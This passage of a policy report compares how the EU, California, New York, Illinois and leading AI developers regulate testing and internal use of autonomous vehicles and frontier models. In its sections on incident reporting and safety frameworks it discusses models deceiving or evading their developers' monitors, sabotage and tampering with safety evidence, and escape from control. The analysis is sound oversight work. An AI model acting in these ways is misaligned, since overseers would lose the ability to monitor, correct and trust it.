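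Meszaros and colleagues expect such schemes to fail because they read Article 2 as applying the Act to any system that affects people in the EU, wherever its provider is based. This argument works well against a company that merely moves its servers abroad. It is less useful against the silent device, where the question is whether the work counts as testing. It is weakest when a Belgian company collects data to train a model and then hires an Indian company to test the model on patients in India. Those patients are outside the EU, so the AI Act may not cover the test, although the GDPR still protects the people whose data the company collected in Belgium.

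Other laws therefore cover parts of each case, but they don't replace the AI Act. The GDPR regulates how a developer handles records, and addresses only indirectly whether its model misses tumours. Medical-device law covers safety and performance. But *Medical AI at Risk* (2026), the campaign group Health Action International's case for keeping the AI Act's safeguards in healthcare, argues that device law does not fully address biased training data, a lack of transparency or unequal results across groups of patients. A silent trial could reveal such unequal results, perhaps only to the developer.

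A very strict reading of the Act would also cause problems, because regulators could treat genuine research as commercial and drive it to countries with looser rules, Meszaros and colleagues warn. They ask for guidance on silent tests and a clearer definition of real-world conditions. Until that definition exists, the problem with the silent device is unclear wording more than a real exclusion, and the problem with the split product is mostly how to check what a company declares.

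### California's three permits

California's rules for driverless cars apply when a car drives on a public road, whether or not anybody can buy it. A company may operate a vehicle in autonomous mode on a public road only as the state permits, and the original testing rules, which Autoblog (2014) reproduced, contain this restriction in the same words. In the 2026 version of *Article 3.7. Testing of Autonomous Vehicles*, the California Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) defines testing as operation on public roads by a manufacturer's staff, contractors or designees to assess, demonstrate or validate the driving system. The DMV's *Article 3.8. Deployment of Autonomous Vehicles* defines deployment as operation on public roads outside an authorised testing programme. An autonomous trip on a public road is therefore either testing or deployment, and the company needs a permit in either case, even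 if it calls a commercial service "research".

A company starts with a permit for testing with a driver. It must first test the vehicles in controlled conditions that resemble the roads where it wants to use them, and reasonably conclude that they are safe there. The test driver sits in the driver's seat, watches the road and must be able to take over immediately. The company needs $5 million in insurance or an equivalent guarantee. It gives the DMV the identification number and software version of every test vehicle, and a representative signs the documents under penalty of perjury. The public can ride along, but the company cannot take payment for the ride.

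The company must also describe its safety case, a structured argument backed by evidence that the driving system does not pose an unreasonable risk. The DMV can consult outside experts when it reviews the description. For a permit to test without a driver, the description must also explain how remote staff will help the vehicle, how the vehicle will interact with police and fire crews, and what happens if passengers misuse it.

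A deployment permit is the last stage. California DMV's *New Autonomous Vehicle Regulations Strengthen Oversight and Enforcement, Authorize Trucks and Transit* (2026) announced the current rules on 28 April 2026. Companies must drive 50,000 test miles in each phase for light vehicles, or 500,000 for heavy ones, which the state previously banned from operating autonomously. Up to 400,000 of the heavy-vehicle miles in a phase can come from other jurisdictions if the company files California's reports on them. An application for deployment also needs collision reports and data on hard braking from the previous year. If the cars can drive themselves without a human ready to intervene, the company must report every time one stopped in a traffic lane and needed a person to move it.

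Testing over 50,000 miles can reveal common faults but provides very little evidence about the risk of deaths, since American drivers cover roughly 100 million miles for each fatal crash. The safety case has to make up for this lack of evidence, and its quality depends heavily on the company's own evidence. The mileage requirement is still stricter than anything in the EU's testing rules, which regulate real-world tests that providers choose to run but set no minimum amount of testing before sale.

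### Uber's dispute and the exclusion of driver assistance

In December 2016 Uber began using self-driving Volvos in San Francisco without a test permit, with an employee behind the wheel of each car. California law defined autonomous technology as able to drive without a person's active control or monitoring, and Uber argued that its cars didn't qualify because they needed constant supervision. It compared them to Tesla cars with driver assistance, whose owners did not need a permit. The California DMV disagreed and revoked the registrations of 16 cars. Uber moved its test fleet to Arizona but later returned to California with a permit.

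Uber's reading had some support in the statute's wording, but it would have defeated the purpose of the permit. Almost every prototype needs supervision at first, so the least reliable cars would have been exempt from the rules. Supervision can also fail, as it did in March 2018, when an Uber test car with a safety driver on board hit and killed a pedestrian in Tempe, Arizona.

The 2026 rules largely rule out Uber's argument. Whether a car is an autonomous test vehicle does not depend on whether a person is monitoring it and can take over. A vehicle also counts as autonomous if its maker designed it "with the goal of" driving itself, even if it can't yet do so reliably. The California DMV can decide whether a vehicle qualifies, whatever the company calls it, using demonstrations, other regulators' reports and media coverage.

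Driver-assistance systems do not require a testing or deployment permit. The rules use the levels of automation published by SAE International, an engineering standards body, and cover only Levels 3 to 5. At Level 3 the car drives itself in some conditions but may ask a person to take over, and at Levels 4 and 5 it does not rely on a person to do so. At Level 2 the car can steer and brake, but the driver must supervise it at all times. Tesla sells its driver-assistance features as Level 2 systems, so customers can use them on public roads without the company obtaining a permit.

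The exclusion is deliberate, and there is a good argument for it. A Level 2 driver is responsible for the car throughout the journey, and requiring permits for every car with lane-keeping would overwhelm the DMV. But the distinction becomes less convincing as the software improves. A trained employee who supervises a Level 4 prototype needs a permitted vehicle, while an ordinary owner who supervises a Level 2 car that handles most of the same streets does not. The owner has no special training and may pay less attention because the car seldom makes mistakes. The rules treat the two cases differently because of the design goal, which the company knows better than anyone else. The DMV can look at other evidence, which limits how far the company can exploit that advantage.

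### How Cruise lost its driverless permits

On 2 October 2023 a hit-and-run driver in San Francisco struck a pedestrian and threw her into the path of a driverless car operated by Cruise, a General Motors subsidiary. The Cruise car hit and trapped her. On 24 October the California DMV suspended the company's deployment and driverless testing permits, effective immediately and with no set end date (*DMV Statement on Cruise LLC Suspension*, 2023).

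The collision was only part of the reason. The department also accused Cruise of failing to disclose full details of the incident, according to KQED's *California DMV Pumps the Brakes on Cruise Driverless Taxis in San Francisco*. The department said the company had not at first provided the complete video. Cruise replied that it had shared the material proactively and swiftly, as *Cruise Shuts Down Self-Driving Cars Due to California Safety Concerns* reports. Either way, the state depended on Cruise for the best evidence of what its car had done.

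Cruise kept the right to test with a safety driver, according to IoT World Today's *Cruise Self-Driving Taxi Operations Suspended in California*. Because the permits were separate, the DMV could restrict the company to this earlier stage without ending its research in the state. Cruise went further and stopped its robotaxi operations across the United States.

The suspension also overrode a more permissive decision by another regulator. The San Francisco City Attorney's *City Attorney statement on DMV suspension of Cruise autonomous vehicles* (2023) noted that the DMV and the California Public Utilities Commission had overlapping authority over driverless cars. The city had asked the commission to require safety standards before letting the services expand, and it now repeated its call for the commission to reverse its approval of unlimited expansion. When a company needs approval from two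 regulators, either can stop its service, which gives some protection if the other makes a mistake.

Since 2026 the DMV has been able to limit a company's fleet size, locations or speed, or the weather in which its cars operate, instead of suspending it. Since 1 July, police officers who see an autonomous car break a traffic rule have also been able to issue a notice of noncompliance, and the manufacturer must respond within 72 hours (Covington, *California's New AV Rules Open Door to Heavy-Duty Deployment*, 2026). Local officials can order cars away from an emergency, and companies must direct their fleets to leave the area within two minutes.

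### What regulators can see during a test

California's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) gets a fairly continuous record of how test cars behave. Depending on the permit and the type of vehicle, companies report system failures, collisions and cars that stop and cannot continue. They must also report miles travelled and hard braking. The DMV can send a "preliminary information notice" to ask about a particular incident and then request more detail. It does not automatically get the full engineering evidence, because the application requires only a description of the safety case and of the non-proprietary aspects of the system's design.

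An EU authority receives more information about a test's design than about its daily results. Before the test starts, the authority can examine the plan and ask whether the people affected have given proper consent. During the test, the provider must report serious incidents, and the authority can demand information or inspect without warning. The provider must also report the final outcome. But Article 60 does not require standard data comparable to what California collects on every mile. If a test goes smoothly, an authority that does not ask questions may therefore learn little between the test's approval and its end.

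California does not apply anything like the EU's consent rule to other people on the road, and it is hard to see how it could. It relies on insurance, test drivers and the power to stop the cars. But its regulator has sources of information that a hospital regulator lacks. Police officers, pedestrians and other drivers can report a car that runs a red light, even if its maker does not. The patient and doctor may not know that a silent diagnostic model made a prediction, let alone a wrong one. The hospital regulator would have to learn about the test from the developer, or find the device during an inspection it had no particular reason to make.

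## California and New York laws on frontier models used in-house

The California and New York laws explicitly mention internal use, unlike the EU's AI Act, but most of what a developer must report to the state about that use stays confidential.

California enacted SB 53, the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, in September 2025. It took effect on 1 January 2026, according to National Law Review's *California Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act Establishes New Compliance Frameworks* (2026). New York's governor signed the Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act on 19 December 2025 and an amendment to it on 27 March 2026, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*. The amendment replaced the act's entire text with one that closely follows California's law. The RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027.

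### Who the laws cover

Both laws define a frontier model as a general-purpose model trained with more than 10^26 computing operations. The total includes later fine-tuning and reinforcement learning. If a company uses 8 × 10^25 operations for the original training run and 3 × 10^25 for reinforcement learning, the total is 1.1 × 10^26 and the model exceeds the threshold, perhaps months after staff began to use it. A company becomes a "frontier developer" when it starts training a model that it intends to train past the threshold, even if it never releases the model.

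The main duties on internal use apply only to a "large frontier developer", one that together with its affiliates had revenue above $500 million in the previous calendar year. The California legislature wanted to avoid burdening smaller companies that are behind the frontier, according to the findings in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), an unofficial copy of the statute. But revenue is a poor guide to what a company without products can build. A start-up could raise billions from investors, train a model past the threshold and use it in-house without earning anything. It would not have to produce a safety framework or risk summaries. It would have to report critical safety incidents, but only large developers face civil penalties for failing to do so. From January 2027, California's Department of Technology must recommend each year whether to update these definitions, and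 it must consider whether outsiders can verify which companies they cover.

New York's law also applies only to models "developed, deployed, or operating in whole or in part" in the state, under section 1425 of the text published by the New York State Senate. A model that runs only in San Francisco for engineers who work there is outside the law, but one engineer using it in Manhattan may be enough for the law to apply. California's Act has no matching clause.

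### What counts as deployment

Under both laws, a developer deploys a model when it makes the model available to a third party for use, modification, copying or combination with other software (Section 22757.11(e) in California and Section 1420(5) in New York). In-house use therefore isn't deployment, but a private trial for one bank is, because the number of users doesn't matter.

The California and New York definitions of deployment both exclude access given to a third party for "the primary purpose of developing or evaluating" the model. This lets a testing organisation such as METR examine a model before the developer publishes its report on it. Without the exception, the developer would have to publish the report before outside testers could contribute to it.

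The word "primary" is hard to apply. A developer could give 50 customers early access, ask for their comments and call the arrangement an evaluation, even though the customers use the model for ordinary work. Neither law specifies whose purpose counts. If customers paid for access or relied on the results, a court would have good reason to reject the label. Neither law defines "third party", so it is also unclear whether sharing a model with a sister company counts as deploying it.

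### Duties at release and during internal use

A frontier developer must publish its transparency report before or when it deploys a new model or a substantially modified version of an existing one. The report gives the release date, languages, types of output, intended uses and restrictions. A large developer must also summarize its catastrophic-risk assessments and their results, and describe how far outside evaluators were involved.

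A large developer's other main public document is its frontier AI framework, which sets out how it manages catastrophic risk across all its frontier models (Section 22757.12(a) in California and Section 1421(1) in New York). The framework must cover the security of unreleased weights and the risks of internal use, including the risk that a model gets around the company's oversight. It must also describe how the company reviews its risk assessments and safeguards when it decides to deploy a model or "use it extensively internally". The company must follow its framework, so any promise it makes there becomes enforceable.

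Each quarter, large developers must send a summary of "any assessment" of catastrophic risk from internal use to California's Office of Emergency Services and to a new office within New York's Department of Financial Services. California lets a developer specify another reasonable schedule, but New York requires the office's agreement. Both states exempt the summaries from their public records laws, and California's legislature justified its exemption on the grounds that disclosure could threaten public safety.

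As worded, the duty to summarise "any assessment" covers only assessments that the company has made, and the company's own framework largely determines how often it makes them. If a framework provided for one assessment of internal use a year, the company might have nothing new to send in the other three quarters.

Every frontier developer must report critical safety incidents, whatever its size and whether or not it has released the model. California allows 15 days after the developer "discovers" the incident. The Act does not define "discovers", so Mondaq's *How GCs Can Get Ahead* advises companies to define it for themselves. New York allows 72 hours after the developer determines that an incident has happened or has enough facts to reasonably believe that one has. In both states the limit is 24 hours if an incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury.

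### What "extensively" leaves open

The undefined word "extensively," which Kwon and Casper call a critical ambiguity, determines when a company must review a model's risks and safeguards before wider adoption. The duties to manage the risks of internal use and to send summaries apply even to light use, so the ambiguity affects fewer duties than their description suggests.

A developer might have 12 researchers who let one model launch training runs and edit monitoring code around the clock, and 3,000 other employees who use a second model to draft emails. The first model could do far more damage despite having fewer users. If the developer measured the extent of use by headcount, it would review the email model and might never review the other one.

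The developer can choose its own measure of extensive use in its framework. If it picks a clear one, such as any use with access to the company's training systems, California's attorney general can hold the company to it. If it repeats the statute's wording, the attorney general would first have to persuade a court what the wording means. A cautious legal department therefore has a reason to be vague. The Carnegie Endowment (2025) reads the provision more strictly, as requiring the framework to explain, before extensive use, which assessments and safeguards the company has in place and why it believes they are adequate. This explanation would help outsiders judge the company's general approach, but not a particular model they don't know exists.

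A precise legal definition would have its own problems. Kwon and Casper consider basing duties on what a model does, such as work the company relies on or access to sensitive infrastructure. This would match duties to the danger well, but regulators would depend on the company to describe the use. The two also consider a threshold for the total computing power used to run the model. That is easier to verify, but it could cover the email model and exclude the one used by the 12 researchers.

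New York can settle the matter without passing another law, because Section 1429 lets its office make rules to implement the Act. SB 53 gives California's Office of Emergency Services no general rulemaking power.

### Critical safety incidents and deception in tests

Both laws list four kinds of critical safety incident, and three of them require actual harm. These three are unauthorised access to a model's weights that results in death or injury, loss of control that causes death or injury, and harm from a catastrophic risk that has materialised. Stealing a copy of an unreleased model is therefore not by itself an incident if nobody has been hurt. According to a California State Assembly analysis, amendments to SB 53 during its passage narrowed some of the categories to actual harm.

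The remaining category is the only one that covers near misses. It applies when a model uses deceptive techniques against its developer to subvert the developer's controls or monitoring, in a way that shows a materially increased catastrophic risk. It excludes deception seen in "an evaluation designed to elicit this behavior".

In such evaluations, researchers might give a model a goal and a way to switch off its monitor, then count how often it does so. If each instance had to be reported as an incident, the state would receive hundreds of reports of behaviour that testers had tried to provoke. The companies that tested most would also appear to have the most dangerous models, which could discourage testing.

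However, a model that deceives its monitor in a test may also do so in real use, and a test is the safest place to find out. Under the exception, the state gets no incident report about deception in a test. The company decides whether the result changes its assessment of internal use. If it does, the result should reach the state in the next confidential summary.

The exception doesn't cover tests of hacking or coding skill, because they aren't designed to elicit deception. A model that unexpectedly hid its actions from its developer during such a test could still cause a reportable incident, which matters for the Hugging Face break-in. A company might describe a test's purpose more broadly after something has gone wrong, and its plans from before the test would be the best evidence against that description.

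### Catastrophic risk and lawful federal activity

The framework, the summaries and the risk assessments in the transparency report all concern "catastrophic risk". Both laws define this as a foreseeable and material risk that the development, storage, use or deployment of a frontier model will materially contribute to a single incident that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people or causes more than $1 billion in property damage. The incident must involve the model giving expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, evading the control of its developer or user, or carrying out a cyberattack or a crime such as murder or theft without meaningful human oversight. A cyberattack in which an employee guided an in-house model step by step would probably fall outside the definition, although misuse by staff is one of the main dangers of internal use.

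The laws exclude information that is already public in a "substantially similar form" from a source other than a foundation model. A model that repeats a textbook adds little danger, but one that assembles scattered facts into working instructions adds much more. The phrase "substantially similar form" suggests that the exclusion would not cover such instructions. However, the developer judges whether the information is similar enough, and has an interest in finding that it is.

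Another exclusion covers harm caused by a model in combination with other software if the model did not materially contribute to the harm. This protects a developer from blame for someone else's program. Because an AI agent does most of its work through ordinary software tools, a developer might argue that the tools caused the harm, but that argument is weak if the model chose and directed them.

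The exclusion for "lawful activity of the federal government" probably exists because states have limited power to regulate federal agencies. A weapon can also injure more than 50 people while working as intended, so without the exclusion a developer might have to describe a lawful military operation as a catastrophic risk and report on it to a state emergency office.

The objection to excluding risks from lawful federal activity is that a model is no less dangerous to Californians when a federal agency uses it. The developer would also have to judge whether the agency's activity was lawful, perhaps without access to classified details. But the exclusion covers only risks from the government's own activity, so the risk of a model escaping the developer's control while staff prepared it for a federal customer would still count.

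Under Section 5(d) of California's SB 53, the Act does not apply to the extent that it strictly conflicts with a contract between a developer and a federal body. This spares the developer from having to break either the contract or the law, but it also means that a secrecy clause in a contract the developer helped write could block a report the state would otherwise receive. New York's amended Act has no such provision.

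### Eight months in-house, then a release

Suppose a company with $2 billion in annual revenue has offices in San Francisco and New York. Staff in both cities start using a new frontier model on 1 February 2027. The company retrains it every week and releases it on 1 October.

| Date in 2027 | Event | Duty | Who learns of it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before 1 February | The company trains the model | Publish a framework; file a disclosure statement in New York | The public learns the company's name and general policy, but not that the model exists |
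| 1 February | 20 engineers start using the model | Manage the risks of internal use as the framework provides | The company |
| 15 March | Another 600 staff get access | Review risks and safeguards first, if the company considers this use extensive | The company |
| End of March, June and September | A quarter ends | Send summaries of any assessment of internal-use risk | The two state offices, in confidence |
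| 10 May | The model hides its actions from a monitor during ordinary work | Report within 72 hours in New York and 15 days in California, if the deception shows materially increased catastrophic risk | The two state offices |
| August | Outside evaluators test the model | No transparency report, because this is not deployment | The evaluators |
| 1 October | Customers get access | Publish a transparency report | The public |

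Retraining a model does not by itself require the company to notify anyone. The company's framework must explain when it considers a model "substantially modified", but that decision matters only for the transparency report, which is required only when the company deploys a model. If retraining in April made the model twice as good at finding security flaws, the company would not have to publish anything until October, even if it openly called the change substantial. The states might learn of the change from the June summary if the company had reassessed the risk.

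The October report must summarise the company's assessments of the model's catastrophic risks. Neither law requires the report to mention that staff had used the model for eight months, what access the model had or what happened on 10 May. Both states publish annual reports on incidents, but they anonymise and combine the information. The public might therefore learn in 2028 that a model had deceived its developer, but not which model or company was involved.

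If the company had no staff or computers in New York, the state would receive no summaries and no report of the May incident. New York's law would begin to apply to the model in October, when New Yorkers could use it.

### Kwon and Casper's three gaps

Kwon and Casper compared the AI Act, the two state laws and a proposed federal evaluation bill, and identified three gaps in the rules on internal deployment: unclear scope, assessments that fail to keep up with changing systems, and regulators' lack of information. The California and New York laws do the most to resolve the problem of scope because they clearly cover in-house use by large developers. It is still unclear when the review is due and which outsiders count as third parties.

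The problem of changing systems is more serious. A company can fine-tune an in-house model on its own code and connect it to other models, and the combination may behave in ways that none of the models did alone. It can also develop several versions of one assessed model, each for a different job. Customers normally want a product to stay stable, but a company doesn't face that pressure with a model it uses only in-house. Kwon and Casper suggest that certain capabilities or new high-stakes uses should trigger a fresh assessment, although companies might then train models to pass the tests. In the example above, the company retrains its model about 13 times between quarterly summaries, though these are still better than no regular report.

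The lack of information makes the other two gaps harder to fix. Both laws prohibit materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, except reasonable ones made in good faith. California's maximum penalty is $1 million per violation, less than 0.2% of the annual revenue of any company it can apply to. New York can charge up to $3 million for later violations, but penalties of any size deter little if nobody can detect the false statements.

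Employees may be the only people able to discover a serious danger in a model used in-house. California bars developers from retaliating against staff who report such a danger, but only if their job involves assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents. An engineer without such duties who sees an in-house model evade its monitor can report a legal violation under older whistleblower law, but the new Act does not protect them if they report a danger that breaks no rule. Legislators removed contractors from the bill's protections before it passed. *California AI Law Created Illusion of Whistleblower Protections* (Winshell, 2025) criticises the late changes to the bill for narrowing who is eligible. New York's Act has no whistleblower provisions.

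### California's first year

In *Trust but Verify*, a Carnegie Endowment report from November 2026, Singer, Ziosi and colleagues defend SB 53 as a way to gather evidence before lawmakers commit to stricter rules. They argue that acting too early could entrench rules that don't work, while waiting could leave the public exposed to serious harm. SB 53 relies on companies to design their own safety practices and disclose the evidence for them, and the government is supposed to verify their claims. One of the writers has since joined the California Office of Emergency Services, and another Anthropic.

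The report is mostly a guide to decisions the state still has to make, such as which companies to cover, how detailed frameworks should be and how to sort incident reports by urgency. It also recommends substantial additions to the law already in force, including stronger evaluation, fuller reporting of serious incidents and a response to the possibility that AI will fully automate AI research. Many of these additions concern internal use, because a company would probably automate its research in-house first.

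Critics doubt that the state can fulfill its role, since it has no independent way to check the summaries. Americans for Responsible Innovation's *Why SB 53 Would Be Inadequate As A Federal Standard* (2025) predicts that enforcement would depend on the press, whistleblowers and the attorney general's suspicions. Press reports are least likely to help with a model that no outsider has used.

The best defence of the law is that disclosure can come before detailed rules. The American Enterprise Institute's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) calls mandatory transparency the right starting point for a technology that changes too fast for such rules to keep up. This argument is persuasive for released models, but less so for models that outsiders cannot examine.

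### Illinois's audits

Illinois is trying to supply some of the missing verification through its Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act, SB 315, which became law in July 2026 and copies most of the California and New York rules. Large developers must send summaries of their internal-use risk assessments to the state's emergency management agency, and report critical safety incidents to that agency and the attorney general within 72 hours, according to Illinois Senate GOP's *New Law Establishes AI Safety and Transparency Standards* (2026). The law takes effect on 1 January 2027, and its most important addition, an annual audit by an independent third party, begins a year later, according to Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI*.

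The Act sets rules for auditors' access and for publishing audit results, according to LegiScan's *IL SB0315*. For an in-house model, an auditor with good access could check whether the company reviewed its safeguards before 600 more people started using the model, and could compare a confidential summary with the full assessment.

Auditors may also hesitate to offend a client. Jefferson Public Radio's *‘Evaluators’ are supposed to keep AI from killing us all. No pressure* (2026) reports that Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, a California legislator, sees a possible conflict of interest because evaluators sign contracts with the companies they assess. A METR employee told a California Senate hearing that auditors feel "soft pressure" to stay on good terms with AI companies, according to CalMatters' *Newsom touts an AI kill switch to halt dangerous OpenAI, Anthropic releases*. Financial auditors face much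 the same problem, which is a reason to regulate auditors rather than do without them.

Two California laws signed in September 2026 create a register of AI auditors and a voluntary state credential for verification organisations, but neither requires developers to have an audit (Mondaq's *California Establishes First-in-the-Nation Framework For Verifying Independent AI Auditors*). In November an expert group convened by Governor Gavin Newsom recommended compulsory independent testing during training, development and deployment (Random Lengths News' *California Strengthens Nation-Leading AI Safety Standards* (2026)). CalMatters reported that the group also suggested that the state consider assigning auditors itself and that it shorten the deadline for reporting incidents from 15 days to 48 hours. From 7 December, legislators can introduce bills to carry out the recommendations.

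## Developers' own safety policies and what triggers them

Before any state required it, the leading AI companies began publishing policies that link safeguards to a model's abilities. The usual trigger is a capability threshold, a level of dangerous ability at which the policy requires stronger protection. A company can test a model at any time, so a threshold can apply during training, long before California or New York requires a transparency report. But the company sets the threshold, runs the test and interprets the result.

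OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) is in its second version. OpenAI said in August 2026 that it was rewriting it, but does not appear to have published a new version by the end of November. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) reached version 3.4 in July. Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) reached version 3.1 in April, the same month Meta published its Advanced AI Scaling Framework.

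### OpenAI's High and Critical levels

OpenAI tracks three kinds of ability: biological and chemical, cyber, and AI self-improvement. It chose them because they could lead to severe harm, which it defines as killing or gravely injuring thousands of people or causing hundreds of billions of dollars in economic damage. A model reaches the High level if it significantly increases an existing risk, for example by helping a novice make a known biological weapon. It reaches Critical if it creates a new kind of risk, for example by helping an expert develop a weapon as dangerous as the worst natural pathogens.

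When a model reaches the High capability level, OpenAI must protect its weights during development and put safeguards against misuse in place before release. If the model is High in cybersecurity, OpenAI also needs safeguards against misalignment (a model acting on goals nobody intended) before large-scale internal use. When a model reaches Critical, OpenAI must have safeguards in place during development, whether or not it plans to release the model. OpenAI must halt further development until it has specified which safeguards would meet the Critical standard.

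Read literally, the halt ends once OpenAI has written a standard, even if it has not met it. However, another part of the framework requires safeguards that "sufficiently minimize" the risks while development continues, and OpenAI judges what is sufficient.

A Safety Advisory Group of OpenAI leaders reviews the test results and recommends what to do. OpenAI's leadership appoints the group's members to one-year terms. The chief executive, or someone the chief executive names, makes the final decision and can act without the group. The board can reverse decisions, and one of its committees can review them and demand reports.

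OpenAI has kept the right to lower its safeguards if another developer releases a High or Critical model without comparable protection. It would have to confirm the release rigorously, find that lowering its safeguards does not meaningfully increase the overall risk, announce the change, and stay more protective than the other developer. These conditions make the exception fairly narrow, although OpenAI decides whether it has met them.

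### Anthropic's thresholds and Risk Reports

Two of Anthropic's four thresholds concern chemical and biological weapons. A model reaches the lower one if it can significantly help people with basic technical training make a weapon of a known kind. It reaches the higher one if a well-funded team could use it in place of one of the few hundred specialists who can develop a new kind. The third threshold covers AI systems that a company relies on heavily and gives extensive access, which could plausibly let them carry out sabotage that makes a later catastrophe more likely. The fourth covers models that can automate research. Anthropic has no separate threshold for cyberattacks, although it restricted access to Mythos because of the model's hacking skill.

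For each threshold, Anthropic lists what it plans to do itself and what it thinks the whole industry should do. If AI could automate research, for example, Anthropic plans to keep central logs of all critical AI development and use AI to search them for security threats and suspicious behaviour. Its recommendation for the industry, which is much harder to meet, is that developers should be able to argue convincingly that no malicious insider, including the chief executive, could use the model to cause a catastrophe. Anthropic does not promise to meet the industry recommendations if its competitors don't.

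Many of the firm commitments are about reporting. Anthropic must publish a Risk Report every three to six months. The report must cover its released models and any internal models that pose significantly greater risks than those already covered, including at least any internal model used for large-scale, fully autonomous research. If Anthropic finds between reports that a model in internal use poses much greater risks from misalignment or automated research than any it has publicly analysed, it must publish an analysis within 30 days.

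The public would therefore learn more about such a model than it would from California's confidential summaries. But the 30 days start when Anthropic makes its finding, and by then staff are already using the model. Under this rule, Anthropic has to tell people about internal use but doesn't have to meet any conditions for it.

The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, an employee in charge of carrying out the policy, decide whether the risk assessment is adequate and whether to go ahead. If their case depends heavily on the risks that other companies' models already pose, they also need approval from the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, an outside body that helps choose the board.

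### Google DeepMind and Meta

Google DeepMind sets Critical Capability Levels, at which a model could pose severe risks without extra protection. Google DeepMind (2025) says it applies some safety and security measures as a normal part of development, before a model reaches one of these levels. Version 3.0 of its safety policy, published in September 2025, extended safety reviews to large-scale internal use of models that reach the advanced levels for AI research. Version 3.1 added a second kind of threshold, Tracked Capability Levels, in some areas.

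An internal governance body must approve a documented safety case before Google DeepMind deploys a model widely, according to ConductAtlas, which tracks changes to company policies. *Google DeepMind’s Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, an independent analysis, welcomes the new levels and a stricter security standard. It also calls the governance section thin and notes that the framework still relies on the company's own judgement, with little outside accountability.

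Meta's April framework expanded how the company evaluates chemical and biological risks, cybersecurity and loss of control, according to CalcSnippets' *Meta’s Advanced AI Scaling Framework Is a Sign*. Loss of control is notable because it can happen even when a model has no customers. Meta's previous framework covered only cyber, chemical and biological risks. That framework required Meta to stop developing a model that reached the critical risk level, but only to withhold release of one that reached the high level. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* lists Meta and Anthropic among eight companies with conditions for halting development, though Anthropic has since changed its conditions.

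The policies of the other three companies compare as follows.

| | OpenAI | Anthropic | Google DeepMind |
|---|---|---|---|
| Thresholds | High and Critical levels for biological and chemical, cyber and self-improvement abilities | Known and new chemical or biological weapons; misaligned AI in high-stakes settings; automated research | Critical Capability Levels, plus Tracked Capability Levels in some areas |
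| During training | Security at High; full safeguards at Critical, or a halt until OpenAI specifies them | Promise to delay in two situations that depend on competitors | Some measures before a model reaches a level |
| Before internal use | Misalignment safeguards for large-scale use at High in cyber | No fixed conditions; public analysis within 30 days of finding much greater risk | Safety review for large-scale use at advanced AI research levels |
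| Before release | Misuse safeguards at High | Misuse safeguards at the weapons thresholds | Safety case |
| Who decides | Chief executive or a delegate; the board can reverse the decision | Chief executive and Responsible Scaling Officer; sometimes the board and trust as well | Internal governance body |
| Main exception | Lower safeguards if a competitor releases a comparable model with weaker ones | No promise to follow industry recommendations alone | Wide internal discretion |

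### Why some thresholds apply before release

A model that can help a novice make a known biological weapon is dangerous mainly because many people could ask it for help. Before release, only employees can ask, so refusals and filters would stop very few people. Anthropic used similar reasoning in May 2025 when it decided that its security standard for such models need not cover sophisticated insiders. It argued that the danger came from large numbers of users getting access to an unguarded model, and that the few employees able to steal one made little difference. The argument is weaker for new kinds of weapons, because one well-funded team with a stolen model might be enough to cause serious harm.

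A model's weights can be stolen as soon as they exist. A thief can retrain the stolen model to stop refusing requests, so the public version's safeguards offer little protection. OpenAI therefore requires strong security while it develops a model rated High, although it can wait until release to add safeguards against misuse.

A model with access to computers could also escape its developer's control before any customer uses it, and developers often give models more access than customers do. Anthropic expects the near-term risk of sabotage to be greatest inside AI companies, where a model could influence the training of later models and tamper with the evidence about its own safety. OpenAI's cyber thresholds reflect the risks of both misuse and loss of control. Criminals need access to a model to misuse its hacking skill, but the model itself could use that skill to get around the company's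 monitoring. OpenAI notes that this could undermine its control of every other risk, so its policy requires misalignment safeguards for large-scale internal use of models that reach its High cyber threshold.

The developer is the most likely user of a model that automates AI research, and the benefits and risks both begin when the developer's engineers start using it. OpenAI warns that progress could become too fast for its current oversight to identify new dangers. A threshold that applied only at release might take effect after the model had already helped build its successor.

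Anthropic and OpenAI both use the speed of progress as one test of automated research, but with very different limits. Anthropic's threshold is met if a model could replace all of the company's research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost, or if AI progress doubles in speed and automation is a plausible reason. In Anthropic's example, computing power and algorithmic efficiency each improve threefold in a year, for a combined gain of 9 times. At double the speed, a year would bring two years of progress, or 9 × 9 = 81 times.

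OpenAI's Critical level for self-improvement requires either an AI research scientist that outperforms humans or the ability to produce a new generation of models in a fifth of the time that equal progress took in 2024, sustained for several months. Anthropic's speed test would probably apply much earlier, although the two companies use different baselines. Once a model reaches the threshold, OpenAI's policy is stricter because the company must halt development if it has no adequate standard, while Anthropic's duty to delay depends on what competitors are doing.

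OpenAI's framework has a weakness at the High level for self-improvement, which a model reaches when it is as useful as giving every researcher a capable mid-career engineer as an assistant. The only safeguard listed for this level is security. The critical post *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework* points out that the misalignment safeguards for internal use appear only under cyber. A separate part of the framework suggests a report on misalignment safeguards for High models that can also act for long periods without direction, but only as a potential response. A model could therefore do much of the company's research before the clearest safeguards on internal use applied, although a model that good at programming would probably also be High in cyber.

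Developers need tests to know whether a model has passed a threshold. OpenAI can choose to test a model partway through training if its forecasts suggest a severe risk before release. Otherwise, the main tests happen just before deployment, and a model could pass a threshold weeks before anyone tests it.

### Astra and the Critical cyber level

OpenAI had been testing Astra for several days when it announced on 7 August 2026 that it could not rule out the Critical level, according to OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026). It did not formally designate the model as Critical, but its framework also requires extra safeguards for models it forecasts will reach that level, so it had reason to act before it was certain. Help Net Security's *OpenAI locks down Astra over potential critical cyber capabilities* (2026) reports that the company took the same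 approach to advanced biology in 2025.

OpenAI then paused any work with Astra that did not meet stricter security requirements, which included isolated test environments, limits on network and tool access, and stronger protection for the model's weights. It also planned to ask government agencies and independent safety organisations to test Astra's cyber capabilities before release.

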